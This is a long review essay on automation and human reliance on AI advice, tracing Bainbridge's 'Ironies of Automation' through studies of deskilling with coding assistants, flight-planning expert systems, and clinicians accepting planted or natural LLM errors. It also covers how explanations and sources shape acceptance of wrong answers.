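In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic argument that passive use causes harm later. She wrote about industrial plants in which a computer controlled the process and an operator watched for trouble. Designers had automated the work because they considered the operator unreliable, but they still expected the operator to take over whenever the computer could not control the process.

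To take over, an operator must know how the plant behaves. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that they develop this kind of knowledge only by trying things and seeing the results. An operator who just watches does neither. Yet the person who takes over needs more skill than average, because a breakdown is likely to involve unusual conditions.

Experienced operators forget what they once knew, and newcomers never learn it. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A plant could therefore run well for years before anyone noticed the loss of skill.

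Skilled people also need to know what is currently happening. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to make a quick decision after hours of watching a computer run the process lacks that feel, however good their training. The engineer who takes over a circuit layout with five unconnected wires has the same difficulty.

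Bainbridge also applied the argument to advice. A person who follows a computer's instructions reacts more slowly than one who works out the sequence of actions, and gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". Bainbridge added that it makes little sense to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence the instructions lack. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

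*Ironies of Automation* supports its argument with examples, some of which show people who were far from passive. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual control. In an experiment Bainbridge cited, computer assistance made performance worse because operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Pride in a skill or a sense of responsibility can keep people involved even when a machine could do the work.

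### Learning with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested the part of this argument that concerns newcomers. The study came from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. Shen and Tamkin randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups. All knew Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises with Trio. Both groups had instructions and web search, and one also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

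The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, or about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin report 17%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. People with the assistant were not significantly faster on average, but all of them finished both exercises, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

Shen and Tamkin think errors explain much of the difference. The typical participant without the assistant ran into three errors and had to resolve them alone, while the typical participant with it ran into one. Fixing some of these errors required understanding how Trio works, and the quiz covered the same ideas. This fits Bainbridge's claim that people learn a system by acting on it and seeing what happens.

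The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted participants who had the assistant by how they used it:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
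| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows, who let the assistant do the reasoning, averaged about 33% on the quiz. The 12 in the bottom three rows, who used it to understand the material, averaged about 69%, and the group without the assistant averaged roughly two-thirds. On these figures, only the people who let the assistant do the reasoning learned less than the group without it.

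The groups are tiny, though, and people chose how to work. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio, just as the technicians who stay active may know the equipment best. Random assignment shows that having the assistant reduced learning on average, but not that someone who has it write everything would learn twice as much by asking about concepts instead.

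The table also shows that users can be busy without doing the reasoning themselves. The people who repeatedly had the assistant fix or check their code sent it between 5 and 15 messages, took the longest and learned the least. Participants who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it. In control rooms, employers made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but Bainbridge had found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

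Many participants did not use the assistant passively. Recordings were available for 25 of the people who had it, and of these, 21 asked it to explain something and 9 never asked it to write code, even though the researchers paid a flat fee and told everyone to work as fast as possible. But an earlier trial run suggests that many people will hand over the work when they can. In that trial, 35% of the participants who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in a second trial with stricter warnings. The researchers then recruited people from a different platform.

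Participants spent an hour with Trio, a library they didn't know, which is a short test of an argument about careers. They also had no need to know Trio afterwards, and people at work may try harder to learn a tool they will use again. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, since agents require even less of the user, but their study did not test one.

Evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have is scarcer. Shaw and Nave cite a multicentre observational study in which endoscopists' unaided performance declined after they had become used to AI assistance during colonoscopies. Bainbridge predicted this kind of decline, but the AI was an image-reading system, and an observational study cannot rule out other changes over the same period. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which AI help improved people's writing, but the improvement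 disappeared when they next worked alone. Those participants failed to gain a skill, which is a milder result than losing one they already had.

Evidence that users lose skill is also not direct evidence that they become worse at catching a machine's errors. Shen and Tamkin's quiz included faulty code, but nobody then gave the two groups an assistant that made mistakes and counted how many each group caught. The studies of radiologists and teaching experts described earlier suggest that knowledge helps people catch such mistakes. Together with the quiz results, they make it likely that passive learners would be poor at it. An experiment that followed the same people as they learned and then checked an assistant's work would be much better evidence.

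### When the skill is not worth having

Losing a skill matters only if the skill was worth keeping. Few people regret being unable to calculate square roots by hand, and a technician who will see a certain pump once in a career has little reason to study it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice, for example in assessing risks. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact form of a command will matter less as AI writes more code, and they left code-writing questions out of their quiz.

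A simple sum shows when learning pays for itself through better filtering. Let L be the hours it takes to learn the subject, n the number of future cases, p the share of cases in which the machine is wrong, g the increase in the share of those errors that the person catches, and h the hours that each uncaught error costs. Learning is worth the time if

n × p × g × h > L

Suppose a technician needs 4 hours to learn about a pump, the assistant is wrong in 10% of cases, and each uncaught error wastes 10 hours. If the knowledge lets the technician catch an additional 40% of all the assistant's errors, it saves an average of 0.1 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.4 hours per case, so the technician recovers the 4 hours after 10 cases. If the assistant improves until it is wrong in only 1% of cases, recovering them takes 100 cases.

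The reply is therefore sound for many tasks, and it becomes stronger as the machine improves. But although each technician may be right to skip the learning, the workplace can end up in the position Bainbridge described, with nobody left who can recognise the rare failure. The calculation also changes if an uncaught error mostly harms someone else. A technician who counts only their own wasted hours will learn less than a building owner who risks a flood would want.

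People may misjudge, even for themselves, whether the time an assistant saves is worth the learning they lose. In Shen and Tamkin's study, participants who had the assistant write everything finished only about two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked it about concepts, and scored 26 percentage points lower. Some participants with the assistant said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention. Saving those minutes was reasonable for someone who would never use Trio again, but not for someone about to use it every day.

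### How far the old finding carries over

People with access to a wrong answer they were free to ignore still did worse than people with no assistant, which supports the direction of the effect. But not all users become passive. Many of the programmers used their assistant to learn, and about a third of the participants in one puzzle experiment hardly used theirs. A fair version of the old finding is that an assistant that will do all the reasoning makes passive use easy, and a substantial share of people use it that way.

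We should not expect the size of the effect to carry over. Even within Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people followed between 58% and 80% of the wrong advice, depending on whether they had pay and feedback. How many people become passive evidently depends on what they stand to gain or lose and whether they find out about their mistakes.

Users still become passive, but the mechanism has changed. In the puzzle experiments, people controlled the dialogue and still adopted wrong answers, so passive use does not require the machine control that Woods criticised. Machine control may still make passive use worse, which an experiment could test by having the same language model lead some conversations and follow in others. Bainbridge's mechanism holds up better because it concerns what people practise. A programmer who never has to fix an error gets no practice at fixing errors, whatever kind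 of machine is involved.

The old advice to keep users involved still holds if involvement means thinking about the problem. Making people type, keep a log or send more messages does not make them think about it. Reading the task before asking for help, asking why a solution works, and finding out whether an answer was right all look more promising. Only the last has support from a randomised experiment here, and that experiment combined it with pay. Designers can also require users to commit to an answer before they see the machine's, an approach tested in a separate set of experiments.

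## Can users tell when the machine is beyond its competence?

Expert systems were brittle on cases their designers had not foreseen. Designers usually left the final decision to a person who knew the subject, which *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) describes as the typical "safety valve". This works only if the person notices when the program is wrong. Even someone who thinks carefully about the problem needs a way to notice a bad answer, and the program's own suggestions may make that harder.

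### Thirty pilots and a bad route

Airlines often have to change a flight's route in the air because of storms, traffic or a medical emergency. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave this job to 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The pilots used an experimental program that displayed current and forecast weather on a map and calculated the fuel and arrival time for up to four routes. Each pilot worked with one of three versions, which the researchers assigned at random:

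- In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the program filled in the fuel, times and altitudes.
- The constraints version added a search tool. The pilot could set the most turbulence and rain that was acceptable, and the program found the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic version had both tools and also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case, calculated to avoid all turbulence and rain.

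After about an hour and a half of training, the pilots worked through four cases while thinking aloud. The third was a flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, through an area of scattered thunderstorms, some too tall to fly over. The researchers chose it because it exposed a weakness in the program, which treated weather forecasts as certain. When the limits were no turbulence and no rain, the program recommended an eastern route between two severe storms, which could have grown together because summer storms in Texas are volatile. When the limits allowed light turbulence and rain, it recommended a better route to the west. Pilots with the automatic version saw the eastern route first and had to relax the limits or sketch their own route to get the western one.

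| Pilots out of 10 who | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: flew the program's preferred route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: flew the less efficient southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: flew the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues stress in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan as another did, but the counts were only four and one. If the choice of design made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 30% of experiments of this size.

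The first case provides firmer evidence. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the program chose the one it preferred, while only two of the 10 who had to sketch a route arrived at the same one. Chance would rarely produce such a difference. But the program's route in that case was acceptable, and so was every route the pilots chose in the first, second and fourth cases. The experiment therefore shows clearly that a suggestion influences people's choices, but it gives a much less precise estimate of how often suggestions lead people into danger.

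### What the pilots noticed

As the last row of the table shows, nine of the 10 pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction in the third case, more than in either of the other groups. The bad choices therefore can't be explained by pilots simply accepting what was on the screen.

Their commentary shows where their reasoning failed. Several of them looked at the suggested eastern route and then produced a western one. They rejected the western route because moderate turbulence was forecast at some altitudes on its last third. With no other alternative in mind, they went back to the eastern route without asking what would happen if the forecast for the storms beside it was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

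In the first case, the version of the program affected what pilots thought about. North of the storm, the pilot could either turn towards the destination or continue further from the weather. Pilots using the sketching version had to choose the next navigation point, so they zoomed in and saw that the shorter path ran close to the forecast storm. Some then remarked that the storm might move further than predicted, and six of the 10 chose a more cautious northern route. Most pilots using the other versions looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine, and accepted it.

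Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" a shallow explanation. The label describes the outcome, but a designer needs to know that pilots considered the forecast's uncertainty only when the task led them to look at the part of the map where it mattered.

Making pilots do more of the planning also had drawbacks. In the second case, four sketching pilots flew south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer than flying north. Three pilots in that group never looked at the winds. In the third case, one sketching pilot went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Another ended up with the dangerous eastern route without any suggestion, because he chose each navigation point by looking only at the nearest storm. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

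Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan and change routes from the ground. Smith and colleagues (1997), who cover both groups, conclude that a suggestion early in a person's own analysis can influence how that person assesses the situation, as well as how they judge the alternatives. This is a problem for filtering because people normally check an answer against their own picture of the situation, and the check is weaker if the answer has already shaped that picture.

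### Did knowing the limits help in the 1990s?

The pilots knew that forecasts can be wrong and that thunderstorms are dangerous, but those who accepted the eastern route failed to apply this knowledge to the case. Neither flying experience nor computer experience was visibly related to how well a pilot did, although a modest relationship could easily go undetected in a sample of 30.

Nobody tested whether an explicit warning about the program's weakness would have helped, but the designers' experience suggests that it might not have been enough. They knew exactly how the program handled forecasts, and had predicted that pilots who received a suggestion would think less about uncertainty. Yet they realized that this mattered in the first case only when the sketching pilots flew further from the storm. Layton and colleagues admit that they had overlooked the same thing as the pilots who used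 the automatic version.

Users can therefore know a machine's limits and still not recognise a case that lies beyond them. It is easy to tell a pilot that the program treats forecasts as certain, but to use that fact, the pilot must notice that today's route, unlike yesterday's, is safe only if the forecast is right.

Regular users of a narrow program have a good chance of learning to notice when it is beyond its competence. A dispatcher who worked with the flight planner every day would see the same kinds of cases repeatedly, and might come to distrust any route that passed close to a growing storm. The pilots had only one afternoon with it, so the experiment probably understates what people can learn about an expert system. It is unclear whether long use of a language model teaches as much.

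### Why a language model's limits are harder to learn

Suppose a technician asks an assistant 30 questions about pumps and every answer is right. A machine that is wrong in 10% of such cases would still answer all 30 correctly about 4% of the time, so even after 30 correct answers the technician cannot safely conclude that the error rate is much below 10%. If the technician then asks about boilers, those answers are useful evidence only to the extent that success with pumps predicts success with boilers.

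Users of a machine that covers many subjects constantly have to guess which questions it can answer. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed why a more capable model can perform worse when people guess wrong. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while a second does arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may conclude that it can do all of mathematics. If that user asks it 10 questions of each of the three types, a third of the answers will be wrong. A user who knows that the first model can do only arithmetic, and asks it nothing else, will get no wrong answers.

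To find out how people make these guesses, the researchers collected 18,972 judgements about questions on 79 topics. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer did not change the estimate. The changes that did occur were regular enough for the researchers to train a program to predict them. The program's predictions imply that people are more likely to change their estimate after seeing a wrong answer (46%) than after seeing a right one (32%).

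Some of the expectations were badly mistaken. Participants who saw Llama-2, a 2023 model, correctly answer an economics question about consumption and income became more confident that it could solve a short arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. In another pair of questions, the model correctly tracked three football players as they swapped positions, then failed a question with almost the same wording. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave this kind of unevenness its popular name, the "jagged frontier", in 2023.

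Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well people's predicted expectations matched what each model could do. Let y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it does not, and let b be the probability that a person gives to a correct answer. The score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where α sets how much the wrong answers count relative to the right ones. Dividing the total by its highest possible value gives a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1, both kinds count equally, and GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. With α = 99, which represents someone who uses a model only when at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379. The best was 0.392, for Alpaca, a small and much weaker model.

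The researchers conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, but the scores support this only weakly. At α = 99, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. The scores imply that people were, on average, a little over 60% confident that GPT-4 and Alpaca would correctly answer questions they went on to fail. The two models differ by about one percentage point, in a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The score also doesn't reflect how many questions a model fails, and GPT-4 failed fewer. The more robust finding is that after seeing one answer, people expected each of the eight models to succeed on the questions it would fail.

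A second obstacle to learning a language model's limits is that they change. Current models have no trouble with arithmetic of that kind, so knowing Llama-2's weaknesses no longer helps. An expert system could change too, as R1 did when it gained thousands of rules, but R1 still configured the same company's computers. A new language model can perform differently in every subject at once, while the chat window looks the same.

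In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of model matters. They wrote 437 open-ended questions about skin diseases from case reports that had appeared after the models' training data ended. Gemma 3 answered 37.5% correctly and GPT-5 answered 77.1%. When the models could search medical documents before answering, these figures rose to 60.2% and 80.5%. A doctor who had learned when to distrust Gemma 3 would need to relearn this after the hospital switched on the search tool, and again after it changed the model.

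GPT-5 also scored 92.7% on multiple-choice questions from established medical tests. The open-ended questions differ in format as well as novelty, so unfamiliar cases may not explain the whole gap between 92.7% and 77.1%. Still, a doctor who judged the model by its exam results would probably expect too much from it in new cases.

Finally, a language model's output may look equally professional whether or not the task is within its competence. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) compared a human-expert version of an engineering design document with sections written by several language models. When the models were carefully prompted, text-similarity software could not distinguish their sections from the experts'. A close reading showed that the generated sections set requirements too early, specified too much, and contained unsupported numerical estimates. The pump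 program, by contrast, sometimes asked irrelevant questions that showed users it had reached its limits. The engineering study did not test whether practising engineers would have caught the faults, which would require an experiment with users.

### Planting errors in the advice

Several recent trials put people in much the same position as the pilots in the third case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of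 the doctors chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, including three with sound recommendations, so the drop in the other three must have been larger. It was about 28 points if the errors affected only the cases that contained them.

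However, the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice. Part of the difference may therefore come from losing good recommendations rather than following bad ones, and the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better without an assistant. Since everyone had the training, the trial also can't show whether training helped, only that 20 hours of it did not make the errors harmless.

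Simply prompting doctors to think about a machine's reliability has also produced disappointing results. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which some doctors went through a step meant to match their trust to the accuracy of a program that listed possible diagnoses. They were no more accurate than the others, and overestimated the program's accuracy by about 30%. The researchers suggest that the step failed because it included nothing to help doctors tell whether they were trusting the program too much. Like the pilots, these doctors had no sign that something was wrong in a particular case.

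David Woods, whose 1985 essay had raised the question of filtering, returned to it with Dane Morey and Mike Rayo in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025). They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses review 10 past intensive-care cases and rate their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, sometimes without AI and sometimes with the output of an algorithm that estimated the risk of an emergency. The algorithm was an early-warning tool, not a language model. It could display a predicted risk, highlight the data relevant to the patient's condition, or do both.

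*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, the three researchers' 2025 article in AI Frontiers, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The percentages express the change in participants' concern ratings as a share of the gap between their ratings for emergencies and for other patients when they worked alone. If they normally rated emergencies four points higher, a loss of 100% is a shift of four points in the wrong direction, enough to give an emergency the rating of an ordinary case.

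The misleading predictions did most of their harm in cases that participants handled easily without AI. As with the pilots, people had the knowledge to reject the machine's output but did not use it. The patient's vital signs and laboratory results stayed on the screen throughout, but data that did not support the prediction had little effect even when highlighted. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), similarly found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

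These figures describe the algorithm's worst cases, which the researchers deliberately included, and most participants were undergraduates, so the size of the loss does not indicate how experienced nurses would do on a normal shift. The direction and mechanism of the old finding about pilots both recurred, which is more relevant to that finding than the size of the loss. A recommendation changed how people read data they could interpret correctly without it.

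The learners in another trial had less knowledge to fall back on. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave AI explanations to 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over having none. The students' confidence did not indicate whether they were right, so checking only the answers that felt doubtful would not have reliably caught their errors. The next section covers whether the wording of an explanation adds to the danger.

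### When a visible sign separates good answers from bad

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes a model makes by itself. Chanda and colleagues avoided this problem by using errors that Llama 4 made naturally. They asked 46 doctors who work in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions alone, then showed them the assistant's answer with the sources it cited. The doctors judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

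This design records what happened when the doctor and the assistant disagreed and one of them was right. The doctors adopted right advice in 64% of cases and wrong advice in 35%. That gives a signal-detection sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7, so their ability to tell right advice from wrong was modest, and a criterion (c) of almost exactly 0, so they had no general tendency to accept or reject. Splitting the cases by what the doctors thought of the sources gives a very different picture:

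| Doctor's view of the cited sources | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 65% (15 of 23) | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| None supports the answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 8% (2 of 25) | 1.0 | +0.9 |

When no source seemed to support the assistant's answer, the doctors rejected nearly all of its wrong advice and two-thirds of its right advice. When a source did seem to support it, they accepted most of both. The sources mainly affected how willing the doctors were to accept an answer.

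Using the sources this way was reasonable, because the assistant was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the doctors found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. But a sign that is usually right doesn't protect users when it is wrong, which is when they need to notice the machine's error. The pilots had relied on a similar sign when they saw that the program's route stayed clear of the forecast storms.

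The split is based on only 48 cases of wrong advice, and the doctors' ratings may not have caused their decisions. Doctors who already found an answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously, although the instructions asked them to judge the two separately. Still, the range from 8% to 65% within one study shows why we can't use the old experiments to estimate how often people in general accept advice beyond a machine's competence. The rate depends heavily on whether people can see any reason to doubt the answer.

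### Fewer failures and signals of doubt

The best argument against applying the flight-planning result to today's assistants is that it concerns cases where the machine is wrong, which have become rarer. If a machine is wrong half as often, people accept fewer errors unless they become at least twice as likely to accept each one. In the dermatology study, the assistant led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

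A more accurate machine can improve this balance further. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI system that reads tissue samples and is not a language model. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Reviewers who used it corrected 477 of their own diagnoses and became less accurate in 32 readings, only 12 of which met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

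Twelve cases out of 120 errors is a low rate, and it counts against the idea that people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. But some of the reviewers may have been wrong before they saw the AI's answer, in which case adopting it made them no worse. They were also doing one well-defined job with the tissue sample in front of them, which is closer to using an expert system every day than to asking a chatbot about law in the morning and medicine in the afternoon. A later section discusses how far high average accuracy justifies simply following the machine.

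The other part of the argument is that a language model can indicate when its answer is uncertain. Layton and colleagues proposed a similar safeguard for the flight planner, which would warn the pilot when a route passed too close to a developing storm or stop the program from suggesting that route. Designers can write such safeguards only for weaknesses they know about, but brittleness comes from unknown weaknesses. A language model can estimate its own confidence without a list of known weaknesses. Steyvers and colleagues found such estimates informative, and displaying them could give users the case-by-case warning that the pilots lacked.

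Such signals have drawbacks. The dermatology assistant checked whether it had found enough documents to answer a question and, if not, searched again, up to a limit of three rounds. It found enough for only 45.5% of the multiple-choice questions. If it had given no answer to the rest, users would have had no help with more than half of the questions. If it had answered them with a warning, users would have seen the warning so often that they might have learned to ignore it.

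People may also disregard a warning such as "I may be wrong about this" when it follows a definite diagnosis. The nurses were swayed by misleading predictions even though they already had data on the screen that contradicted them. Changing the answer itself may work better, for instance by offering two possible diagnoses and the test that would distinguish them. In 1994, Layton and colleagues similarly suggested displaying the best route in each direction and letting the pilot choose. They expected this to make pilots look at the weather again, but cautioned that pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one of them was poor.

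Whether any of these designs works depends on what people do when the machine fails, so a test has to include cases where it fails. Morey and colleagues recommend observing people and machine together on cases where the machine does well, moderately and badly, because an average can hide rare, severe failures. Without its third case, the flight-planner experiment would not have recorded any unacceptable routes.

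## Does fluent explanation make wrong advice harder to reject?

A red bar showing a misleading prediction swayed the nurses, and a suggested category swayed the radiologists, both without any supporting argument. A language-model assistant usually gives reasons for its answer in clear prose and can respond to objections. Builders of expert systems wanted explanations both to help users reject bad advice and to persuade them to accept good advice. These aims can conflict, because an explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice may work just as well when the advice is wrong.

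### Persuasion without fluent prose

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had 20 practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system that offered three kinds of explanation. A trace lists the rules that led to a conclusion, which for the pump program would be rules 1 and 2. A justification gives the reasons behind a rule, which here would be that the motor can't run if its relay passes no current. A strategy explanation describes the program's overall plan, which could be to check the electrical supply before the moving parts.

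In Ye and Johnson's study, explanations made the advice more acceptable to auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. Greater acceptance does not show that the auditors became better at telling right conclusions from wrong ones. Language models offer justifications without being asked, whereas MYCIN could print a trace but not a justification. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to check. Those are also the fields where a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could do the most harm.

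Expert systems were persuasive partly because they were computers. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) described an experiment with 84 people. Participants considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice was presented as coming from an expert system and written as "if A, conclude B" rules, which suggests that stiff, mechanical text can also be reassuring.

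Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, then looked at how people responded to wrong advice. Of 71 participants, 36 agreed with the expert system every time it was wrong. Compared with the 35 who disagreed at least once, they reported less mental effort, remembered less and found the cases easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had simply trusted the program. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which people either weigh an argument or go by surface cues, such as who is making it.

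The two groups differed in how they chose to behave, so the comparison cannot prove that a lack of effort caused the agreement. Some participants may have agreed because they had independently reached the same wrong answer. Still, the result shows that people can accept a great deal of wrong advice without fluent prose. It also suggests that people who read a fluent explanation may find its argument convincing, while people who only glance at it may take its length and polish as signs of competence.

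An explanation may help people understand a system without helping them reject its wrong advice. *Evaluating XAI* tested a program that advised people on managing their diabetes and explained its advice with either the rule behind it or examples. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow advice even when it was wrong. Neither improved their performance compared with no explanation.

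### A record of the reasoning or an argument for the answer

When an expert system is wrong, its trace gives the user a way to find the mistake. In the empty-tank case, a technician who reads rules 1 and 2 closely can see that the program never checked why the relay was off, although omissions are hard to notice.

The justification for an expert system's rule was separate from the computation, so the inference engine would apply the rule in the same way even if the justification were false. The explanations that language models write are even further removed from the computation, because they need not reflect how the model reached its answer.

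Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, prompted ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. They got a usable paragraph both times. If a model can argue roughly equally well for either answer, a good argument is weak evidence that the answer is right. An expert system, by contrast, could print a trace only for a conclusion that its rules supported.

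Tone is not much help in judging advice either. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that language models give advice on very different subjects in the same voice, which leaves people who cannot check the advice on a particular subject with little to go on. By contrast, a human adviser who knows pumps but not boilers will often sound less sure about boilers.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

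Kim and colleagues tested how explanations affect reliance by giving 308 people in the United States eight questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half the answers were wrong, half included a paragraph of explanation, and half included three links to sources, in every combination. Participants could open the links but not search the web, and they never learned whether an answer was right.

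The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of an earlier group answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil (the correct answer is no). The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the assistant, and the sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) calculated from these rates.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
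|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +0.1 | −0.8 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which happened here because the wrong answers tended to be more plausible. Many people would have given the wrong answers without any help, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages themselves.

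On average, adding an explanation lowered the criterion by about 0.2 and hardly changed sensitivity, so people became more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Adding sources instead made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because it raised sensitivity by about 0.4 and hardly changed the criterion.

Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. When responses included an explanation but no sources, right answers scored 5.52 and wrong answers 5.51. Participants evidently could not tell from the explanation alone which answers were right.

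Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves, and people accepted 69.7% of the answers with these explanations, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent ones. One contradictory explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. The researchers did not plan the contradictions, and with only three of them, something else about those questions may explain part of the gap. If contradictions do make people more cautious, a model that writes more coherently will remove one of the few warning signs in its wrong answers.

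The benefit of sources depends on their quality and on whether people use them. The links were real and relevant, and the pages behind them were mostly accurate. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway, and they were still wrong most of the time. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link.

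This result is compatible with that of the dermatologists described earlier, who accepted most of the assistant's wrong advice when a source seemed to support it. A source helps people reject a wrong answer if it leads them to information that contradicts the answer, but makes them more likely to accept it if the source only appears to confirm it.

These participants were also paid volunteers answering trivia questions, and their answers had no consequences for them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of over-reliance on AI in studies of experts doing realistic tasks from their own work. All four studies it covered that found no over-reliance involved such experts and tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the relative effects of explanations and sources than about how often a professional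 would accept a wrong answer.

### Does it help to ask further questions?

A user who doubts an explanation can ask the assistant for another, which is an advantage over a program that could only print its rules again. Kim and colleagues examined this in a smaller study, where 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 attempts, and people ended up agreeing with the wrong answer in 9 of those.

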